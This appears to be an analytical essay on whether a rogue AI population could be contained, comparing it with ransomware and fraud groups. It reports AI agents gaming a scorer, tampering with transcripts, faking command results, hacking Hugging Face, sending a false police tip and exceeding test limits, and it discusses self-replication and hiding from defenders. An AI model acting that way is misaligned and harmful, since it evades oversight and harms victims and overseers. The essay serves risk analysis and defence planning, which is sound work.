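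An agent can also run its own copy of the weights on a rented or hacked machine. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so nobody would have to steal them, and the developers can't recall the copies. The machine's owner could delete the agent or unplug the machine, but may not know the agent is there.

| Where the agent runs | Who could stop every copy | What they would have to know |
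|---|---|---|
| On its developer's computers | The developer | That its agents are misbehaving |
| On a company's model, over the internet | The company, unless the agent can switch to another model | Which accounts the agents use |
| On its own copy of the weights | Nobody, though each machine's owner could stop one copy | Where every copy is |

Only agents that have their own weights would clearly be a rogue AI population, because in the other two arrangements a company can still end the run. The agents did not have their own weights in any of the 2026 incidents described below.

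### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, on a system that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

The best independent account is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given hacking tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they aimed to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

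#### Missed chances to stop it

OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour well before the break-in. According to the technical report it published afterwards, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

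The agents then overloaded an internal service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way onto the internet the next day.

Few of the obstacles to stopping criminals applied here. OpenAI knew whose agents they were, owned the test, and needed no court order or help from a foreign government. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Even an owner with full control can fail to act on an alert that looks minor at the time.

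#### Who noticed, and how they found the source

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from one foothold to administrator-level control in several parts of its network.

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, using AI to pick out important signals from its security records. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company says it also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Nobody can recall this model because its weights are published, but defenders can use such models too.

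At that point Hugging Face had detected the attack and identified it as the work of an autonomous AI system, but could not attribute it. It didn't know which model the agents used, or whether they were calling a company's model or running their own weights. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been cancelled. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own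 investigation.

The two companies therefore solved the case by comparing records. If the agents had been running their own weights on strangers' hacked machines, a second company with matching records might not have existed, or might not have been looking.

#### What ended it

The attack on Hugging Face ended a week before anybody knew whose agents were behind it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

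Agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests after investigating that day's alert, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down the family of models mainly responsible and locking away their weights. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
|---|---|---|
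| OpenAI's staff trace an alert to the hacking test | 27 June | 14 before |
| Agents regain internet access | 8 July | 3 before |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 0 |
| Hugging Face cuts off access | 13 July | 2 after |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 after |
| The companies connect their investigations | 20 July | 9 after |
| OpenAI reports the model family shut down and locks the weights | 23 July | 12 after |
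| OpenAI shuts down one more version | 29 July | 18 after |

Most of these dates come from the two companies, because METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident. OpenAI has an interest in looking responsive, but its report also includes the missed alerts, and Hugging Face's statement supports the dates for its side of the incident.

The Hugging Face break-in was traced to OpenAI's models in nine days, whereas governments named LockBit's alleged leader more than four years after the group's first known attacks. But OpenAI wanted to find the source and stop it. It telephoned Hugging Face to ask for help cancelling the stolen passwords, which criminals don't usually do. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious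 intent.

Stopping the agents did not remove everything they had made. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access. LockBit's leaked software was similarly useful to attackers outside the group.

### Incidents that the owner found late

Anthropic, like OpenAI, took a while to learn what its agents had done. On 30 July, it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

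According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. So in those cases, neither the victim nor the models' owner spotted the intrusion at the time.

A fourth incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an intrusion that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January and that the company discovered only in August. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what agents did) but missed a group of tests with internet access. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The company found no other cases as serious.

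A complete record of what a ransomware group's members did would help the police investigating them. Anthropic had such records and still took about seven months to find one break-in, because nobody had looked in the right place. Reading the records also takes a lot of work. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing to study them, and warned that the AI agents doing much of the reading were often unreliable.

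#### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes much less serious actions. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

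One of the forms was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip on 18 July, while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It posed as someone who might know about the case.

Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received “false homicide tip”* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months. Going by the reported dates, the warning came nearly 12 weeks after the tip.

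The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time, but it gave the police no reason to suspect an AI agent. Agents whose individual actions are this small could escape notice for a long time, much as 911 S5's customers hid among ordinary households.

Once Anthropic understood the problem, it suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. It could do that alone, with a single decision, because the agents were running on its systems.

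### Whether agents could run without an owner

An agent that escaped its developer would have to support itself. RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers four parts of that job: getting resources, copying the weights out, installing them on other computers and staying there. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models in 2025 and found that they could do many of the individual tasks but were not yet a credible threat.

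Later models have got further. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether models could spread between cheap household devices, such as Android TV boxes. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. In one, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five attempts, according to Saxton.

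Smaller models, which are easier to run on such devices, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with working replicators possible soon after. They estimate that such a population might double in days. It would also have no central point to shut off.

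The tests made the task easier than it would be in real life. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, says Anthropic removed some security steps. In passages Saxton quotes, Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound and say they don't yet have a full rogue replicator. A model that can spread across unprotected test devices may fail to spread across real ones, especially if somebody is trying to remove it.

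Speed is another serious limit. Anthropic connected 15 TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 18 English words a minute. In the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's network, the 15 boxes would have written fewer than 14,000 words. Agents this slow could still spread, but they would struggle to carry out an attack like that one.

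### Compared with criminal groups, point by point

The table assumes that the agents run their own weights. If a company can still switch them off, they are much easier to stop than a criminal group in almost every respect.

| Point of comparison | Effect on stopping them | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest and deterrence | Harder | There may be nobody to arrest |
| Copying | Harder | A copy needs no recruitment or training |
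| Computing power | Easier for large models, less so for small ones | Large models need specialised machines |
| Money and human helpers | Easier if the agents need them | Payments and helpers can be traced |
| Safe havens | Somewhat easier | Agents have no citizenship, but their machines may be in uncooperative countries |
| Governments' motive to act | Probably easier | The agents could harm every country |

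#### Arrest and deterrence

Arrests seem to have contributed much of the success in the cases that came closest to suppression, such as 911 S5. Police could arrest a person who had released rogue agents or was helping them, but otherwise they could only target the machines the agents were running on.

Threats might not work on the agents either. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A LockBit affiliate equally willing to sacrifice their own interests for the group would not have left out of fear after Operation Cronos.

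The agents responded to the idea of being checked by trying to hide. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that cheated. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests, and according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Still, it would be unwise to assume that monitoring makes agents behave better.

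Defenders would have one advantage against a rogue AI population that they lack against a criminal group. They wouldn't have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who was at the keyboard, or wait years for an extradition, before deleting a program. They would still need a legal right to access the machine it was running on.

#### Copying

LockBit had to find its affiliates, and it let them keep most of each ransom. Each new copy of an AI model starts with the same abilities as the original, because the weights include everything the model has learned.

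A rogue AI population that copies itself quickly could grow much larger during any delay in stopping it. Suppose it doubled every five days, a figure chosen only to illustrate Zhou and Freeman's "days". In the nine days it took to trace the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI, the population would grow to about 3.5 times its original size. In the 20 weeks that the US and Britain took to sanction Hypercore, the company that took over some of Aeza's addresses, it would double 28 times, to more than 250 million times its original size. It would presumably run out of suitable devices long before then.

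Copies of one model probably have the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one might stop many. But Gootloader's operators defeated a search rule by rewriting their script, and capable agents could do this themselves. Zhou and Freeman point out that, unlike ordinary malware, an AI replicator could work out how to use devices it had not seen before. In their tests, a small model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

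#### Computing power

A ransomware group can run its leak site on one cheap server, but the most capable AI models need expensive chips, which are mostly in data centres. A rogue AI population that relied on large models would therefore depend on relatively few companies. Whoever paid for the electricity would eventually question the heavy use, and the companies could disrupt the population quickly once they knew about it.

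Small models could run outside data centres, but they are currently slower and make more mistakes. Agents using them would therefore be the hardest to find but also the least able to do serious damage, though this may change if small models keep improving.

#### Money and human helpers

Agents that rent computers need accounts and a way to pay, so defenders could use some of the same methods against them that they use against scammers. Tether could freeze an agent's cryptocurrency as easily as Xinbi's. Agents might also need a person to pass an identity check, as North Korean IT workers do, and police could arrest that person.

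Agents that break into computers may need neither. OpenAI's agents tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, and OpenAI has found no case in which they succeeded. They still got in, using real users' credentials that they found exposed online.

Agents on stolen devices would also have almost no running costs, because the owners would pay for the electricity. Victims' refusal to pay seems to hold down ransomware groups' income, but it wouldn't affect a population that didn't need an income.

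#### Safe havens

LockBit's alleged leader is safe from extradition as long as he stays in Russia. A rogue agent would not be a citizen of any country, so no government would automatically owe it protection. But a government might choose to shelter agents it found useful, as Russia allegedly did with Evil Corp's hackers.

The computers the agents run on could be a bigger problem than the agents' legal status. If one country refused to clean up its infected devices, or a bulletproof host there ignored complaints, the surviving copies could spread again after every other country had removed theirs. A population of agents might need only a few neglected computers to survive, whereas criminals need a haven where they can live for years.

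#### Governments' motive to act

Russia could tolerate REvil for years partly because most of the group's victims were in other countries. Rogue AI agents that spread to any poorly protected device would probably reach devices in Russia and China too, so those governments would have their own reasons to remove them. Both governments might even cooperate with the US, although they would probably be reluctant to let foreign investigators examine their networks.

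That motive depends on how much harm the agents are doing and on whom governments hold responsible. In Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise that the American research organisation RAND ran four times, players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. In a real crisis, officials who wrongly suspected a foreign government might spend the first days confronting it instead of looking for copies of the agents, and might lose the help of a country whose machines they needed to clean. When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, it could not name the culprit. It learned four days later, through a lucky exchange about cancelled credentials, that the culprit was an American company running a test.

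## Would a visible rogue AI population for that reason be a contained one?

Visibility would probably help contain a rogue AI population whose agents needed expensive chips in data centres. It would help much less if the agents could run on hacked household devices, because defenders would have to find and delete copies faster than the agents made new ones.

The argument that a visible population would stay contained has four steps:

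1. A growing population uses more computers, money and network traffic, so somebody notices it.
2. Investigators work out which AI system is responsible and where its copies are running.
3. Companies and governments act on what the investigators found.
4. Their action removes copies faster than the agents replace them.

### Where the argument can break

Past cybercrime suggests that people eventually notice large operations. But ransomware groups announce themselves because they want victims to pay, and AI agents running on stolen electricity would have no reason to do so. A better comparison may be the fraud service 911 S5, which ran for about eight years before a journalist named its operator. Somebody might notice a few thousand devices behaving oddly without realising that they belonged to one population.

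Investigators would then need to know which model the agents were using and where the copies were. Identifying the model helps if a company can still switch it off, but not if anyone can download the weights. Finding the copies matters more. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing agents through their internet addresses, but warns that tracking them down could be "effectively impossible". Defenders could delete copies without identifying a human suspect, but they might still need to know who released the agents before deciding how to treat other governments. That need also emerged in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise.

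Criminal cases have often stalled after the culprits were identified, as the case of the bulletproof host Yalishanda did for years. Deleting software should be quicker than extraditing a person, but somebody still has to decide it is worth doing. OpenAI's staff at first saw no need to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Removing copies faster than they return may be the hardest part. Police have done best when they could arrest the people who would otherwise have rebuilt the operation. Seizures alone have achieved less, and many seized DDoS-for-hire sites soon came back. Capable agents could rebuild their operation themselves, so taking away one group of machines might achieve equally little.

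### The 2024 exchange on LessWrong

People who study AI risk argued about much of this in 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum. The discussion began with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post by the French AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024). He was worried about agents that could copy themselves to new computers, support themselves there and adapt to attempts to stop them.

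Segerie's example was an agent that rents a chip for $1 an hour. If it can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for another copy, which can do the same. He expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought the agents could become like an endemic virus, since one surviving copy would be enough to restart the spread.

He called full adaptation, including the ability to hide and resist shutdown, a point of no return. He saw a 60% chance that it would lead to a gradual and irreversible loss of control. But he thought early versions might be stupid enough for people to stop, and he did not expect the first such agents to cause human extinction.

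The main reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI. In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, a page that preserves much of the exchange, he argued that rogue agents would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them, and that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He thought it would be hard to stop them making money from crime but relatively easy to stop them spending it on computing power. He also argued that they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far fewer computers.

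Ngo added that agents using millions of dollars' worth of computing power would in effect be large criminal organisations, which authorities have many ways to detect and suppress. LockBit is a fair test of that claim. Its size gave police more leads and more reason to act, but they took more than four years to disrupt it and did not end it.

Hjalmar Wijk, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, thought it might be very difficult to shut down every rogue agent. In his reply to Ngo, he wrote that agents could pay people to buy chips in shops, set up fake AI startups or find data centres that do little to vet customers. They could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. He pointed out that hacker networks and insurgent groups have been very hard to eliminate, even when governments devoted enormous resources to trying.

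But Wijk agreed that defenders could limit the agents' scale. He did not expect them to get even 5% of the world's AI chips, and thought their position would worsen as governments and companies became more careful about who got new chips.

So the two men disagreed less than it first appears. Wijk doubted that anyone could suppress the agents, while Ngo mainly argued that they would stay contained, meaning too weak to matter. Both could be right. The cybercrime cases clearly support Wijk on suppression, but the evidence on containment is mixed, because LockBit shrank after the police operation while ransomware as a whole kept growing. For Ngo to be right, defenders would have to hold down the whole population of rogue agents, not just the group that attracts the most attention.

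#### Whether defenders can block purchases

Ngo's view that computing power is easy to withhold was the most disputed practical point. In a reply to Ngo, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a model with 5 terabytes of compressed weights would fit on 8 to 12 machines with eight high-end chips each, perhaps linked by ordinary data-centre connections. Defenders would therefore have to control sales and rentals of fairly small groups of machines. Another commenter said they had just rented three such machines without an identity check.

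Governments could make this much harder. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judge that authorities could track chip shipments and inspect data centres with existing technology. But they say there are no working prototypes of hardware for checking a chip's location or of ways to monitor consumer computers. Ngo may be right that purchases are easier to stop than crimes, but only if someone builds a system for stopping purchases.

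### What has changed since 2024

The exchange took place before the 2026 break-ins. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into systems and breaking out of a test, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. The incidents make it harder to argue that agents would never try to get out, but they don't show that any agent could survive without an owner's computers.

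Anthropic's replication tests matter more for the disagreement between Ngo and Wijk, who mostly discussed agents that would buy or rent expensive chips. If small models can spread across hacked TV boxes, blocking purchases won't stop them. The agents in Anthropic's tests were slow and faced weakened security, so Ngo could still reply that such a population would be too weak to matter.

A newer objection is that companies and governments with better models and more money would outbid rogue agents for computing power. A business built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, might have made a fortune in 2011, but today rivals with newer models would quickly put it out of business. An agent with an outdated model could also struggle to earn enough to rent the computing power it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that agents could support themselves by selling services, but it hardly applies to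 agents that steal their computing power.

#### Copies that are harder to find

Defenders might also remove the copies that are easiest to find and leave the ones they can't. Segerie expected this kind of selection to favour agents that preserve themselves. He accepted Ngo's point that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design, but thought open-source developers would make many of the improvements for commercial reasons.

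Even a small hidden minority could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, all doubling every five days, and each day defenders delete 20% of the copies they can find. They cannot find 50 of the original copies or any of their descendants.

| Day | Copies defenders can find | Hidden copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 408 | 200 | 608 |
| 20 | 175 | 800 | 975 |
| 30 | 75 | 3,200 | 3,275 |

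Over the first 20 days, defenders who counted only the copies they could find would see a steady decline of more than 80%, although the total number of copies would by then be almost back where it started.

These numbers are invented, and copies of one model may be too similar for some to hide much better than others. But defenders could easily mistake a fall in sightings for a fall in the population. Police may have had a similar problem with DDoS-for-hire sites, where the second wave of takedowns achieved much less than the first.

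### How quickly defenders would have to work

The earlier equation for growth and removal gives a rough estimate of how quickly defenders would have to work. Anthropic's researchers think a population of agents might double in days, so suppose it doubles every five days and is still far below the limit set by the available machines.

By the earlier formula for takedowns, defenders would have to remove this share of it every day to hold it level:

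1 − 2^(−1/5) ≈ 13%

Containment may be achievable on well-protected computers. A security company that learned to recognise the agents' files could perhaps delete them from most of its customers' machines with one update. But a cheap TV box may have no security software and an owner who never updates it.

A single large action would set the population back by only days or weeks. If it removed 90% of the copies, the survivors would need to grow tenfold to replace them, which would take about 17 days if they doubled every five days. Removing 99% would double the recovery time to about 33 days. A 40% cut, about the largest that researchers measured after the first wave of DDoS-for-hire takedowns, would be reversed in less than four days.

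If defenders acted once a month, the population would double six times between actions and become 64 times larger. Each action would have to remove 63 of every 64 copies, or about 98%, to return the population to its starting size.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the population doubled every 30 days instead, removing about 2% a day would hold it level, and a monthly action would need to remove only half the copies. Defenders who couldn't find many more copies might therefore do better by slowing the spread, for example by fixing the security flaw the agents were using.

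#### How a low ceiling changes the result

No population can keep doubling for long. If the ceiling were 1,000 machines, a single copy would multiply to fill them in roughly 50 days. Raising the ceiling to a million would allow only about 50 more days of growth, because each doubling adds so many copies.

The table compares the two ceilings, still assuming that the population doubles every five days when it has plenty of room.

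| What defenders do | Size with a ceiling of 1,000 | Size with a ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Remove 90% once a month | About 860 just before each action | About 860,000 just before each action |
| Remove copies continuously at half the growth rate | 500 | 500,000 |
| Remove copies continuously at 90% of the growth rate | 100 | 100,000 |

With the same defensive effort, a thousand times as many copies remain under the higher ceiling. Unless defenders can remove copies faster than they multiply, lowering the ceiling may keep the population small more reliably than removing copies.

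Defenders might be able to limit the number of rogue agents that use large models by controlling access to chips. Each copy of Greenblatt's 5-terabyte model would need 64 to 96 chips, so if rogue agents could get only 10,000, they could run about 100 to 160 copies. The chips' owners could also notice the electricity bill.

For small models, the maximum population depends on how many poorly protected devices there are. The size of 911 S5's network suggests it could be very large. It would rise if developers found ways to run better models on cheaper hardware.

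Limiting the number of copies also doesn't cap the harm they can do. One copy of a large model can run many agents at once, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A hundred copies of a very capable model could be much more dangerous than a million copies that write 18 words a minute.

### Whether governments would try harder

The best reason to distrust the comparison with cybercrime is that governments have never tried very hard to stop cybercrime, as the shortage of investigators shows. If a rogue AI population threatened every country, governments could respond with money, soldiers and emergency laws on a scale they have never used against a ransomware group, and even Russia and China might help to remove it.

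This would remove many of the obstacles that have protected criminals. Governments could hire investigators, let security companies delete the agents from other people's machines and order hosting companies to check what their customers are running. They could do much of this within weeks if they were frightened enough.

More effort would not remove the technical obstacles. No government can recall weights that people have already downloaded, or be sure of finding a copy on a computer that is switched off. Somebody could also restart the agents after a successful clean-up. Governments might therefore contain the population but still have to watch for it indefinitely.

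Governments might also act too late. In his replies to Ngo, Segerie doubted that people would react at all to some rogue agents, partly because rules against them would also hinder useful AI. Ngo thought the reaction would depend on how large the agents' operations became. That is plausible, but it means governments would try hardest after the population had grown. If the population doubled every five days and there were enough machines to run the copies, waiting 50 days for proof of serious harm would leave about 1,000 times as many copies to remove.

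Preparation could shorten that delay. Ngo argued that a world able to pause AI development could also easily hold back rogue agents, since both depend on controlling computing power. Greenblatt agreed that this would reduce the danger, but thought cutting off rogue agents completely might be considerably harder than slowing down AI companies. Companies are easier to find because they have employees and addresses.

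### What extreme measures could do

Governments desperate enough to accept severe damage would have other options. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options that the US might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat.

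#### Electromagnetic pulses

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But each explosion would produce a field close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

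Even then, many of the agents' machines might survive. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulses could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the surviving agents. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

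#### Shutting down the internet

Governments could instead try to stop the agents from spreading by shutting down the internet. One method is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go. Most of those companies are probably outside the US.

Another option is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into internet addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine have their headquarters in the US. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups might still work for about a day. Agents that had saved the numerical addresses wouldn't need the system.

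Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some of it.

Vermeer notes that an internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and somebody would still have to remove it. The shutdown would slow the agents' growth without deleting any copies. People would have to organise the clean-up without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to work without it too.

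#### Releasing other AI systems

The third option is to use AI against AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the processing power it needs. In the model, they would lower the ceiling. He also discusses hunter/killer AI, which would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

Hunter/killer AI comes closest to meeting the requirement in the calculations, because it could remove copies every day rather than in one large operation. It could also run openly in data centres while the rogue agents had to scavenge for machines. But nobody has shown that it would work, and Vermeer worries that a system free enough to beat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control. It would also have to break into many innocent people's computers.

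Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans in advance. He is pessimistic partly because he assumes a very capable AI. A weaker population might not know how to find its way around a damaged internet. But governments would be unlikely to cause a global economic crisis to stop a weak population, so these measures may be least reliable when anyone would consider using them.

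He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be far better whenever defenders knew where the copies were. Barnett and colleagues also think shutting down an AI confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward technically, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

### When visibility would bring containment

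Visible rogue agents are most likely to be contained when the people who can see them can also switch off the machines the agents depend on. A cloud company that notices unexplained use of its chips can investigate and close the account the same day. But the owner of a hacked TV box may never know it is infected, and a researcher who does know may have no legal right to interfere with it.

| Condition | Visibility would probably bring containment | Visibility would probably not bring containment |
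|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The agents need large groups of advanced chips | The agents can run on common household devices |
| Finding copies | Most copies share features that defenders can recognise | A growing minority escapes every search |
| Permission to act | Machine owners, companies or police can remove copies quickly | Each removal needs a new court order or a foreign government's help |
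| Timing | Defenders remove copies every day, starting while there are few | Defenders wait for serious harm or act in occasional campaigns |
| Havens | Governments agree to clean up machines in their own countries | One country leaves many infected machines alone |

A population could also fall between the two columns. Its most capable agents might run a large model in data centres, while small copies on household devices stored passwords and looked for new places to run the large model. Companies could prevent most of the harm for a while by shutting down the capable agents soon after noticing them. But they would have to keep doing it, because the small copies could restart the large model wherever they found enough unguarded chips.
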